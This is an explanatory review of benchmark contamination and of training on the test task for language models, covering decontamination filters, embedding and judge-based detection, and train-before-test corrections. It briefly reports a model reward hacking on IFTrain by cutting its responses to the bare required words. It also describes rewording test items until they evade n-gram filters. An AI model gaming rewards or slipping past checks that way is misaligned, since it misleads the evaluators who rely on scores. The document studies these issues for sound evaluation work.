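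During training on IFTrain, the median length of the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 and then to 18, while the reward reached its maximum. Some responses contained little more than the words the condition required. A flat-format version of LIFT-Train that was otherwise much closer to IFTrain didn't have this effect, which supports the researchers' view that the missing check on content was the cause.

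More encouragingly, *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on five broad types of condition (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved performance on most of IFEval's condition types, including some outside those five. Gains were larger for the types covered in training.

Leading models now do much better on IFBench than leading models did in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3% and both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. It is hard to know how much of this is a general improvement, because developers have been able to tune on IFBench and IFTrain since both became public in July 2025.

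Scores on the newer LIFT-Bench depend heavily on how it presents the conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 when each condition applied to one section of a document, but 0.71 when every condition applied to the whole response, as in IFBench. No model averaged above 0.84 in the second setting. However, the much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 there, so this part of the benchmark may not measure overall ability to follow instructions very well.

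### Training on the test task, and a way to correct for it

Overfitting to IFEval is one example of a wider problem. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks, including choosing base training data by how well trial models do on benchmarks.

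*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly selects pretraining data to match benchmarks. It ranks documents by similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier to recognise the highest-ranking ones, and by default keeps the top 10% of the text for pretraining.

Developers can also train on a benchmark's task by accident. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that the training data of Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, contains 33 examples of the inference task that RTE tests. Vicuna beat LLaMA on RTE by 10.6%, while Alpaca, whose data had no such examples, beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two chatbots differ in many other ways, so the examples may not be the reason Vicuna gained more.

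These practices make it difficult to tell whether a new model is more capable or only better prepared. The remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose is to give every model the same preparation before comparing them. They did this as follows:

1. They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated the computation used to train each one as C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.
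2. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe practices of this kind in their reports.
3. They tested all the models on MMLU and GSM8K and estimated how far the newer ones were ahead for the same amount of computation.
4. They fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same task data, going through the data three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public datasets.
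5. They tested all the models again and repeated the estimate.

For the estimates in steps 3 and 5, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the amount of computation below which models only guess, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

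Before the extra training, θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models improved a lot, some of them from the level of random guessing, and the newer ones improved much less.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data. This produced a gap between the copies and the originals much like the one between newer and older models. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the gap disappeared again.

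A second check shows more clearly that the newer models' advantage depended on seeing the answer options. ARC and HellaSwag are also multiple-choice benchmarks, but evaluators usually score them without showing the model the options. They take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with the options listed, newer models gained an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. Newer models also lost their advantage on MMLU when the options were hidden.

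Memorised test answers can't easily explain this, because the questions are the same in both formats. The newer models seem to have become better at choosing from a list of options without knowing much more. This extends Kung and Peng's point about output formats to base models. There is no equivalent check for GSM8K, where the task data presumably teach some mathematics as well as a format, so the reason for the 19-point gap is less clear.

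The correction changes comparisons considerably. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. By one measure, the improvement since November 2023 in the performance developers get from a given amount of computation was only about a sixth as large after the correction.

"Emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, also show up at smaller scales after training on task examples. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at around 10²² computing operations, but at about 6 × 10²⁰ after training on 64,000 task examples. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) likewise reports that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models.

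### Does equal preparation remove real differences?

If a developer has trained a model on a lot of mathematics and an evaluator then trains competing models on the same material, equal scores afterwards do not mean that the models were equal before. The earlier scores matter to anyone who plans to use a model without further training. The correction does not remove every difference, however, because models trained with more computation still scored higher.

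Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept the distinction in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They say direct testing measures how ready a model is for use, while testing after equal training measures its potential, which matters to someone choosing a model to adapt further.

They applied the method to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning each one separately for 24 benchmarks. They then asked how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ:

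τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Fine-tuning could produce this agreement by erasing real differences in what models are good at, so the agreement does not prove that the rankings are accurate. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that this is not what happened. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary new text before any fine-tuning tended to rank higher on benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the agreement seems to reflect something already in the models. But they left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing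 to improve more than a fifth of the models, which probably makes the method look somewhat more dependable than it is.

Suitable training data can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that AIME has no official training set, and that MMLU's is mostly reading comprehension although the benchmark tests knowledge. They also fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. A corrected score is therefore hard to interpret alone. This doesn't show that rankings are unstable, because they varied the data for only one model, and the remedy depends on giving every model the same data.

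Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning, mainly to learn the expected format. It then answers each benchmark question many times, without access to the correct answers, and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority.

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the difference almost vanished after every model had gone through the two steps. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept its lead and had been trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model.

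They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be right, but the experiment can't fully establish it. The published scores come from different papers, whose test conditions may have differed. More importantly, many of the reasoning versions were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the method gives the base model training similar to the kind under study. The result shows that a base model can catch up with a little training, but not that the other models had learned only a format.

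Training on the test questions also sounds like contamination. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the questions they trained on.

There is also a theoretical case for preparing all models equally before testing. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game in which developers decide how much effort to spend on raising their scores on that benchmark alone. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by choosing differently. If the benchmark's organisers instead tune every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

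Organisers can only do this with models they can fine-tune, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. For those models, outsiders have to rely on direct scores, usually without knowing which benchmarks the developers tuned on.

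## How is shared text between training data and tests found?

A developer who has the training data can search it for test items, which are one cause of inflated scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out that leaked test items can lead developers to keep a worse version of a model, so the search protects developers as well as readers of the results.

Searching for exact copies of whole test items finds little, because leaked items usually differ from the originals. They may have new numbers, a different file path or an added template. Most filters therefore look for n-grams that a test item and a training example share, and set a threshold for how much overlap is too much.

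### Tülu 3's rule

Lambert and colleagues compared the prompts in their candidate datasets with the items in all their development and unseen benchmarks. They applied three thresholds:

1. A token in a test item matches if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training prompt.
2. The rule flags the item if more than 50% of its tokens match the same training prompt.
3. A dataset counts as contaminated if its prompts overlap in this way with more than 2% of the items in any benchmark.

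Suppose a benchmark has a 40-token word problem, and a training prompt repeats it with new numbers at positions 10, 20 and 30. The unchanged runs are 9, 9, 9 and 10 tokens long. Each run has at least eight tokens, so every token in it is part of a shared 8-gram. In total, 37 of the 40 tokens match, or 92.5%, so the rule flags the item.

A paraphrase that shares no 8-gram with the test item scores zero, even if it asks the same question and has the same answer. The score can also depend on where the changes fall. If a copy of a 40-token item had new numbers at positions 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, it would keep 35 of the original tokens, but no unchanged run would be longer than seven, so it would also score zero.

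Lambert and colleagues also tried embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which can in principle detect paraphrases. But they found it hard to distinguish a reworded test item from a training example of the same general kind. N-gram matching gave more useful results and detected mathematics problems in which only the numbers differed.

They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with an unseen benchmark. If a dataset overlapped with a development benchmark, they dropped all of it when the model didn't need it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. They released cleaned versions of five datasets.

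| Dataset | Overlapping benchmark | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 11.3% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Safety tests | 5.4% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 3.5% |
| WildGuardMix | Safety tests | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Safety tests | 0.7% |

After several rounds of this cleaning, models trained on the mixture scored slightly lower. The leaked test items may have inflated the earlier scores. But the removed examples also trained the models in mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests, and losing useful training would lower scores too.

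Under the 2% threshold, a dataset could contain 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems word for word without counting as contaminated. One such dataset could raise the score by only about two points, but the Tülu 3 mixture draws on 19 datasets, and each could in principle contain different test problems.

### How long a match, and how much of the item?

According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), the GPT-3 models made n-gram filtering standard practice. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020. For GPT-4 in 2023, the company removed spaces and symbols from the text and checked whether any of three random 50-character strings from a test item appeared in the training data.

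*Tmax* (2026), a project on training models to use a command line, counts a single shared 13-gram as an overlap. It explains that it chose 13 because longer n-grams give fewer chance matches. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which checks synthetic textbooks, also counts a single shared 13-gram. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead samples about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops a training example that contains at least half of them. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, first flags any training example that shares an 8-gram with a test item, then aligns the two texts token by token to decide whether they are similar enough to remove the example.

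These choices give opposite results for the word problem above. The table treats each token as a word and assumes that the training prompt contains only the altered copy.

| Rule | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of tokens in shared 8-grams (Lambert and colleagues) | 37 of 40 tokens | Caught |
| Any shared 8-gram, then a difference of at most 50% (*MeditronFO*) | 3 of 40 tokens differ | Caught |
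| At least 50% of about 20 eight-word phrases (*Rufus-Air*) | At most 9 phrases | Missed |
| Any shared 13-gram (*Tmax*, *Beyond Rephrasing*) | No run longer than 10 | Missed |

The 40-token problem contains 33 overlapping runs of eight tokens. The changed numbers each alter up to eight of these runs, leaving only nine intact. Counting shared runs therefore penalises a small edit much more than counting the tokens those runs cover.

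For this reason, one can't compare contamination rates from different papers without knowing each paper's matching rules. *Beyond Rephrasing* describes its counts as upper bounds on leakage, because a single shared 13-gram may be a coincidence. However, they are upper bounds only for long verbatim overlap, because the paper acknowledges that its check does not rule out paraphrases.

### Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon

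For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used decon, a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses a modified version and explains how it works. The tool indexes the n-grams in the benchmarks and looks for them in each training document. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token. It then scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requiring short items to match more closely than long ones.

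Ettinger and colleagues found that much of the contamination in the late stage of Olmo 3's base training came from existing datasets, including Flan. Some of these datasets contained complete test or validation splits, with template text inserted between the original fields. This can happen because Flan's makers built it from benchmark datasets, and developers sometimes test on a validation split when the official test answers are hidden, as with the reading test DROP.

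The effect of contamination was measured by training models on matched 100-billion-token datasets with and without the contaminated material. Removing it substantially lowered some scores, including DROP, but not others. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it, apparently because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The number of matches is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

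Where scores fell, memorised answers may not be the whole reason. Ettinger and colleagues removed training examples that matched any split of any benchmark, because some of their development tests also use items from the benchmarks' training splits. For DROP alone, they removed more than 60,000 examples, many of which other developers would regard as legitimate training data.

The K2-Horizon team was more selective. For GSM8K and the science test ARC, it counted only matches with the test split. It lengthened decon's n-grams for questions from five tokens to eight and removed documents that scored at least 0.85 out of 1. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests these models on another benchmark should therefore first check the training data for matches, which is possible because most of the data are public.

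In its main count, the team found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents and removed those documents. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches. The worst-affected dataset, a collection of instruction-tuning data with reasoning, had matches in only 0.026% of its documents.

Such tiny percentages can be misleading because they depend on the size of the corpus, not the size of the test. GSM8K accounted for only 966 of the removed documents, but those documents contained 5,218 matches, about four for every problem in the test. The share of test items with a match is more informative than the share of training data removed.

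### Nemotron 3.5's four stages

NVIDIA reports both figures for its Nemotron 3.5 models. It checked the data for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning against 30 benchmarks in four stages:

1. Normalisation reduces each training example to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Candidate retrieval compares the statement with every benchmark question in two ways. One is the share of the question's 8- and 13-word n-grams that appear in the statement, and the other is the similarity of their embeddings. The most similar examples for each question become candidates.
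3. Verification passes a candidate to a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, if the n-gram overlap is at least 0.5 or the embedding similarity is at least 0.75. The judge labels the relationship and rates its severity from 0 to 4.
4. Removal deletes examples that the judge labels as contaminated with a severity of at least 3.

The altered word problem shares only 9 of the question's 33 8-grams, so it would fall below the n-gram threshold. Its embedding would probably still be similar enough for it to reach the judge.

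The pipeline removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the training data. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. The matches included about a quarter of MATH-500 and 15% of IFBench, while eight benchmarks had none. The judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the pairs it examined, so removing every candidate would have discarded a lot of harmless data.

To test the pipeline, NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, from adding typos to translating them. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. N-gram overlap alone found far fewer.

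The judge also wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Its error rate may be higher on real training data, because the unrelated questions came from other benchmarks in the same field. Training data can contain questions much more similar to a test question, such as problems written from the same template. The judge also can't catch an example that the retrieval stage doesn't pass to it.

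### False alarms and misses

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured both kinds of error on 16 public mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The table shows results for 146 of these pairs, which came from datasets and test questions that Xin had kept separate. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the rule flagged. The last column counts removals from all 1.67 million training problems.

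| Removal rule | Precision | Recall | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-exact copy | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Copy or text overlap, including 13-grams | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Copy, or confirmed mainly by a judge model | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

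The judge did much better than any fixed threshold, which supports NVIDIA's approach. However, Xin measured its 98% recall only on pairs that an earlier search had proposed, so the figure leaves out any leaks that search missed. The precision of a fixed threshold can also vary greatly between datasets. On the other 448 pairs, the text-overlap rule had a precision of only 18%.

These error rates also depend on what counts as contamination. Xin treats a problem with new numbers and a new answer as a legitimate training example, so flagging it is a false alarm. Lambert and colleagues regard catching such problems as a success of their method. NVIDIA's judge may label them "method leakage" and remove them if it rates the advantage as serious enough.

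Xin's position is reasonable for a developer who wants to keep good training data, since the altered problem teaches a method rather than the test answer. But if a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, training on a near-copy with new numbers defeats much of the purpose, and removing it seems safer. Removal also loses little data in this case, because even the bluntest rule removed less than 1%.

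False matches can cause much larger losses of data elsewhere. Xu and colleagues lost 17.4% of one multilingual dataset when they filtered the instruction-tuning data for Apertus 1.5, and they say that most of the matches were false. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes Arabic-centred models, reports that Quranic verses, sayings of the Prophet and stock instructions appeared in both benchmarks and thousands of ordinary documents. One passage matched 11,485 documents. The developers reviewed the matches and excluded these passages from them before removing any data.

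Very short n-grams cause the same problem on a larger scale. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that detects attempts to manipulate AI systems, reports that a rule based on runs of four characters removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data. The model's developers switched to a rule based on runs of three words.

### Prompts or answers?

Lambert and colleagues searched only the prompts, because developers often replace a dataset's responses with ones from another model. A search for the original response would then miss a leaked question. NVIDIA also searched only problem statements and acknowledges that this misses leaks through shared answers. *Rufus-Air* searches every turn of a conversation, including the model's replies. *K2-Horizon* splits each benchmark item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, so a document that copies only the question scores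 lower than one that copies everything.

Searching for answers is most useful when they are long and may appear without their questions. In the medical benchmark PubMedQA, for example, each question comes from the title of a research article, and the background passage comes from its abstract, minus the conclusion, which determines the answer. Training on the full abstract therefore exposes a model to the answer without any exam question. For this reason, *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) drops any medical document that shares a 13-gram with the question, passage or answer of a test item.

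Many benchmark answers are a single letter, a number or "yes". These are too short to contain an 8-gram and are common in unrelated text, so for these tests only the question is distinctive enough to search for. In instruction-tuning data, a leaked question normally comes with a response, although that response may be wrong.

### Errors in preparing the text

A search can miss shared text even with a sensible threshold. The same Arabic word can have several spellings, for instance with or without vowel marks, so the *Jais 3* developers converted both the benchmarks and the training data to one form before comparing them. *MultiSynt/MT* is a collection of training text translated from English into 36 languages. Its developers removed matches from the English text before translating it, because a translated test item shares almost no n-grams with the original.

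Shortcuts that speed up the search can also create blind spots. By default, decon looks up an n-gram only at every tenth position. A copied passage of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − n + 1 n-grams, so a search that checks every m-th position is certain to find it only if

m ≤ ℓ − n + 1

A 12-token test item contains five 8-grams, so a search that checks every m-th position can miss the item if m is greater than 5. *Jais 3* reports that the default setting put 7.61% of its benchmark entries at risk of being missed, and that checking every third position instead left none at risk.

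Another error is to leave a benchmark out of the search. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers filtered their training data against four internal test sets but not the public benchmarks on which they also reported results. When they scanned the data after training, they found that 27.1% of a Russian benchmark overlapped with it, including 200 verbatim matches. They had used the benchmark's original source as training data.

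Developers can test a search by planting known matches. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that a 13-gram search found all 28 training passages that researchers had inserted into benchmark items. This shows that the search can find verbatim copies, but not that it can find altered ones.

The same researchers searched their training prompts for Terminal-Bench's canary string, a unique marker that a benchmark's makers include so that developers can find leaked files. They didn't find it, but this is weaker evidence, because a copy of only the task won't contain the marker. NVIDIA found Terminal-Bench tasks copied almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts, with different file paths and added instructions.

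### When outsiders cannot see the training data

All of these searches require access to the training data, including the base model's as well as the instruction-tuning mixture. Lambert and colleagues published and cleaned their mixture, but they started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose base training data are not public. Cleaning the mixture can't undo the base model's earlier training on any test items.

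Ettinger and colleagues raise the same problem for research on reinforcement learning, which mostly starts from models with undisclosed training data. If those data include the test, training with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as training with correct rewards. They therefore released a reinforcement-learning dataset that they had also checked against Olmo 3's base training data, so researchers can study the method without this uncertainty.

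For closed models, outsiders can at least search public text that the developer may have used. Infini-gram mini, a 2025 search engine, lets users count and retrieve exact copies of a string from a compressed index of very large web collections. If a test question appears there, a model trained on similar web data could have seen it, unless the developer filtered it out. A question that doesn't appear could still have been in licensed, private or synthetic data. The K2-Horizon team lists synthetic data made from benchmark problems as one way test items get into training.

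Outsiders who can't check the training data themselves have to rely on the developer's account. A statement that the data were "decontaminated" means little without the n-gram length, the threshold and the list of benchmarks, because some published filters catch an altered word problem that others miss.

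## Does rewording a test question get past the checks, and does it raise scores?

N-gram filters detect shared text, so they can miss a training example that has the same content as a test question but different wording. Such an example is called a semantic duplicate. Language models can produce semantic duplicates in large numbers, and others arise by accident, for instance when two people write the same exercise.

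### Training on reworded tests

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how large the effect can be. They had a strong language model reword each test question, then checked the new version with a filter, such as a search for shared 10-grams. If the filter caught it, the model reworded the question again. In one GSM8K problem about ducks, the model changed "lay 16 eggs per day" to "produce 16 eggs each day" and kept the same numbers and answer.

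They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded tests. The scores are percentages on the original questions.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Translation also worked. Training on MMLU in Chinese gave a score of 80.9 on the English questions, and training on HumanEval solutions in five other programming languages gave 67.1 in Python.

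Yang and colleagues deliberately trained the models on reworded test questions, and did so more heavily than any developer would by accident. They trained the MMLU models on the reworded test 16 times over. They also didn't hold back any part of the tests from training, so the scores don't show whether the models had memorised the answers or learned something that would help with other questions. The results are best read as an upper limit on how much reworded questions can raise scores.

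Rewording can also remove the benefit of a leak. Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on test articles paired with summaries by GPT-3.5 instead of the reference summaries. On XSum, a news dataset, the model scored no higher than one that had never seen the test articles. XSum's reference summaries are unusual, and GPT-3.5's summaries did not resemble them closely enough to help.

### Searching by meaning

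Yang and colleagues built a two-step detector to find reworded questions. It first retrieves the training examples whose embeddings are most similar to the test item's. A strong model such as GPT-4 then judges whether any of them is the same question.

They compared this with simpler methods on 200 pairs of questions, half of them reworded versions of each other and half random. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

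F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 for MMLU's questions on American history.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search and judge | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Embeddings alone were unreliable partly because no similarity threshold suited every subject. A threshold that worked for abstract algebra missed reworded sociology questions, while one low enough for sociology flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The judge's scores probably overstate how well it works, because a random pair of questions is easier to tell apart than two different questions on the same point.

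Yang and colleagues ran the detector on real datasets and found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in Code-Alpaca, which is part of Tülu's human-plus-GPT mixture. This overlap could in principle account for the mixture's whole 10.9-point lead over the human mixture on HumanEval, but it probably accounts for much less, because a model could solve at least some of the problems without having seen them, such as one that asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.

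The detector also found versions of 76 MMLU questions in the chain-of-thought part of Flan, including one about the meat in a Reuben sandwich. Longpre and colleagues had deleted MMLU questions from their collection, but similar questions from other sources remained. The 76 questions are 0.5% of MMLU, so they could have raised a score by at most half a point.

Even MATH's official training split contained versions of 79 test problems, or 1.6% of the test. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit numbers that are "multiples of 11", and the training split has the same problem worded as "divisible by 11". A developer can therefore slightly contaminate a model by using a training split as intended.

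Developers were slow to adopt checks that compare meaning. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the contamination checks that developers had disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. The checks for all nine relied on matching text. Only Gemini 2.5's developers also reported checking for meaning, and they gave no details.

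*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, gives a fuller description of an embedding search, which its developers added to exact and 8-gram matching. The search uses cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The developers kept pairs between 0.75 and 0.95, reasoning that exact matching already finds more similar pairs. But a short question with one word changed might score above 0.95 without being an exact copy or sharing an 8-gram, and then every stage would miss it.

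### What Olmo 3's training data contained

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for duplicates of benchmark items. They embedded all the data used for the Instruct model's instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, plus 1% samples of two base-training datasets. For each benchmark item, they retrieved the most similar texts and used judge models to identify the duplicates. They chose embeddings partly because embedding similarity usually picked out matching pairs better than measures of shared wording did when tested on duplicates they had generated.

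They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP and for 76% of the 468 programming competition problems in a CodeForces test set. Hard CodeForces problems were about as likely to have a duplicate as easy ones.

The CodeForces figure depends on how far one looks. For 28% of the problems, the single most similar text was a duplicate, and the share passed three-quarters only when the judge could examine 100 texts per problem. Checking so many candidates also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. On a validation set, the CodeForces judge mistook 3 of 384 other pairs for duplicates. At that rate, 100 candidates would produce at least one false match for more than half of the problems, even if no real duplicates existed:

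1 − (381/384)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

Spiesberger and colleagues had a further judge re-examine the matches, which should have removed many of the false matches. The study also missed some duplicates. The first judge overlooked 16% of those in the validation set, and the search left out 99% of the base-training data. The MBPP result is more reliable, because for 90% of its items the most similar text was already a duplicate.

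How common duplicates are also depends on what the judge counts as one. For CodeForces, the final judge had to decide whether the training problem gave significant insight into the algorithm needed for a major part of the test problem. That is much broader than asking the same question in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the duplicates they had found by type:

| Relation of training text to test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
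|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| More general version of the problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Translation, or the complementary problem | 3.5% | 13.0% |

One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so a model that can solve the second has most of what it needs to solve the first. But seeing that connection is a large part of solving the first, and many programmers would call these different problems. Only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs are near-copies, paraphrases or translations.

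The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, with their solutions, including at least 70% of the larger ones. An n-gram filter can easily find exact copies, so presumably nobody had used one to check this dataset against ZebraLogic.

The Instruct model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. That is plausible but not certain, because the score had already risen by 10 points during preference training, in whose data they found no copies. Other training can therefore improve performance on these puzzles. The 4.5-point gain is also modest given that half of the test had leaked.

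They stress that they could find this only because Olmo 3's developers publish their data. It would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than models whose data outsiders can't search.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark, a second test meant to measure the same ability. Comparing the three scores helps to separate different effects:

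- If only the half with duplicates improves, the model has probably memorised particular items.
- If both halves improve but the control does not, the model has learned something useful for this benchmark that does not carry over to others. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation.
- If the control improves as well, the model has learned something more general.

They used three benchmarks. MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories in which the model must pick the murderer from two suspects. A program builds each story from a tree of facts, so it can also write a new story around the same facts or change facts that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic's logic-grid puzzles, language models paraphrased the text or replaced details, such as colours with shapes, and a program shuffled the clues. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote new Python solutions.

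| Training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | **TrueDetective** |
| No further training | 66.0 (whole test) | | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| All of the innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| **MBPP** | | | **HumanEval** |
| No further training | 46.4 (whole test) | | 55.3 |
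| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | **ARC-Challenge** |
| No further training | 36.9 (whole test) | | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

MuSR is the study's clearest case of shallow generalisation. Scores rose by 20 to 22 points on both halves of MuSR, and altered versions helped about as much as exact copies, but scores on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, barely changed.

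Memorised answers can't explain much of this gain, because the second half of the test, which had no duplicates, improved just as much. Every mystery is built from the same kinds of fact, such as motive, means and opportunity, so practice on some of them can teach a model what to look for in the rest. The duplicates of the first half were still MuSR problems, so the gain on the second half came from training on the test task.

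The training examples also included reasoning by stronger models. Training on reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5 led to scores 4 to 5 points higher than training on reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, so part of the gain came from the quality of the responses.

Training on texts that resembled the test was not enough to raise the score. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data with the most similar embeddings, its MuSR score stayed between 65.3 and 68.6, which rules out an effect of topic alone. Training on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item would be a closer comparison, and would show whether duplication matters at all for the second half.

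The MBPP results are different. Training on exact copies raised the score mainly on the copied items and lowered the HumanEval score, as one would expect from memorisation. Training on the new solutions raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval, the control, by almost 12. A larger gain on the control is the opposite of shallow generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the duplicates were unusually informative, because each MBPP task came with several different solutions and a comment explaining almost every line. Learning from these could reasonably make a model better at Python. The MBPP scores are also noisy, since the model's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points before this training.

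Another reason for caution about MBPP is that Olmo 3 got fewer than half of the items right before the extra training, even though its data contained a duplicate of every one. A duplicate somewhere in a very large corpus evidently doesn't ensure that a model can solve the problem.

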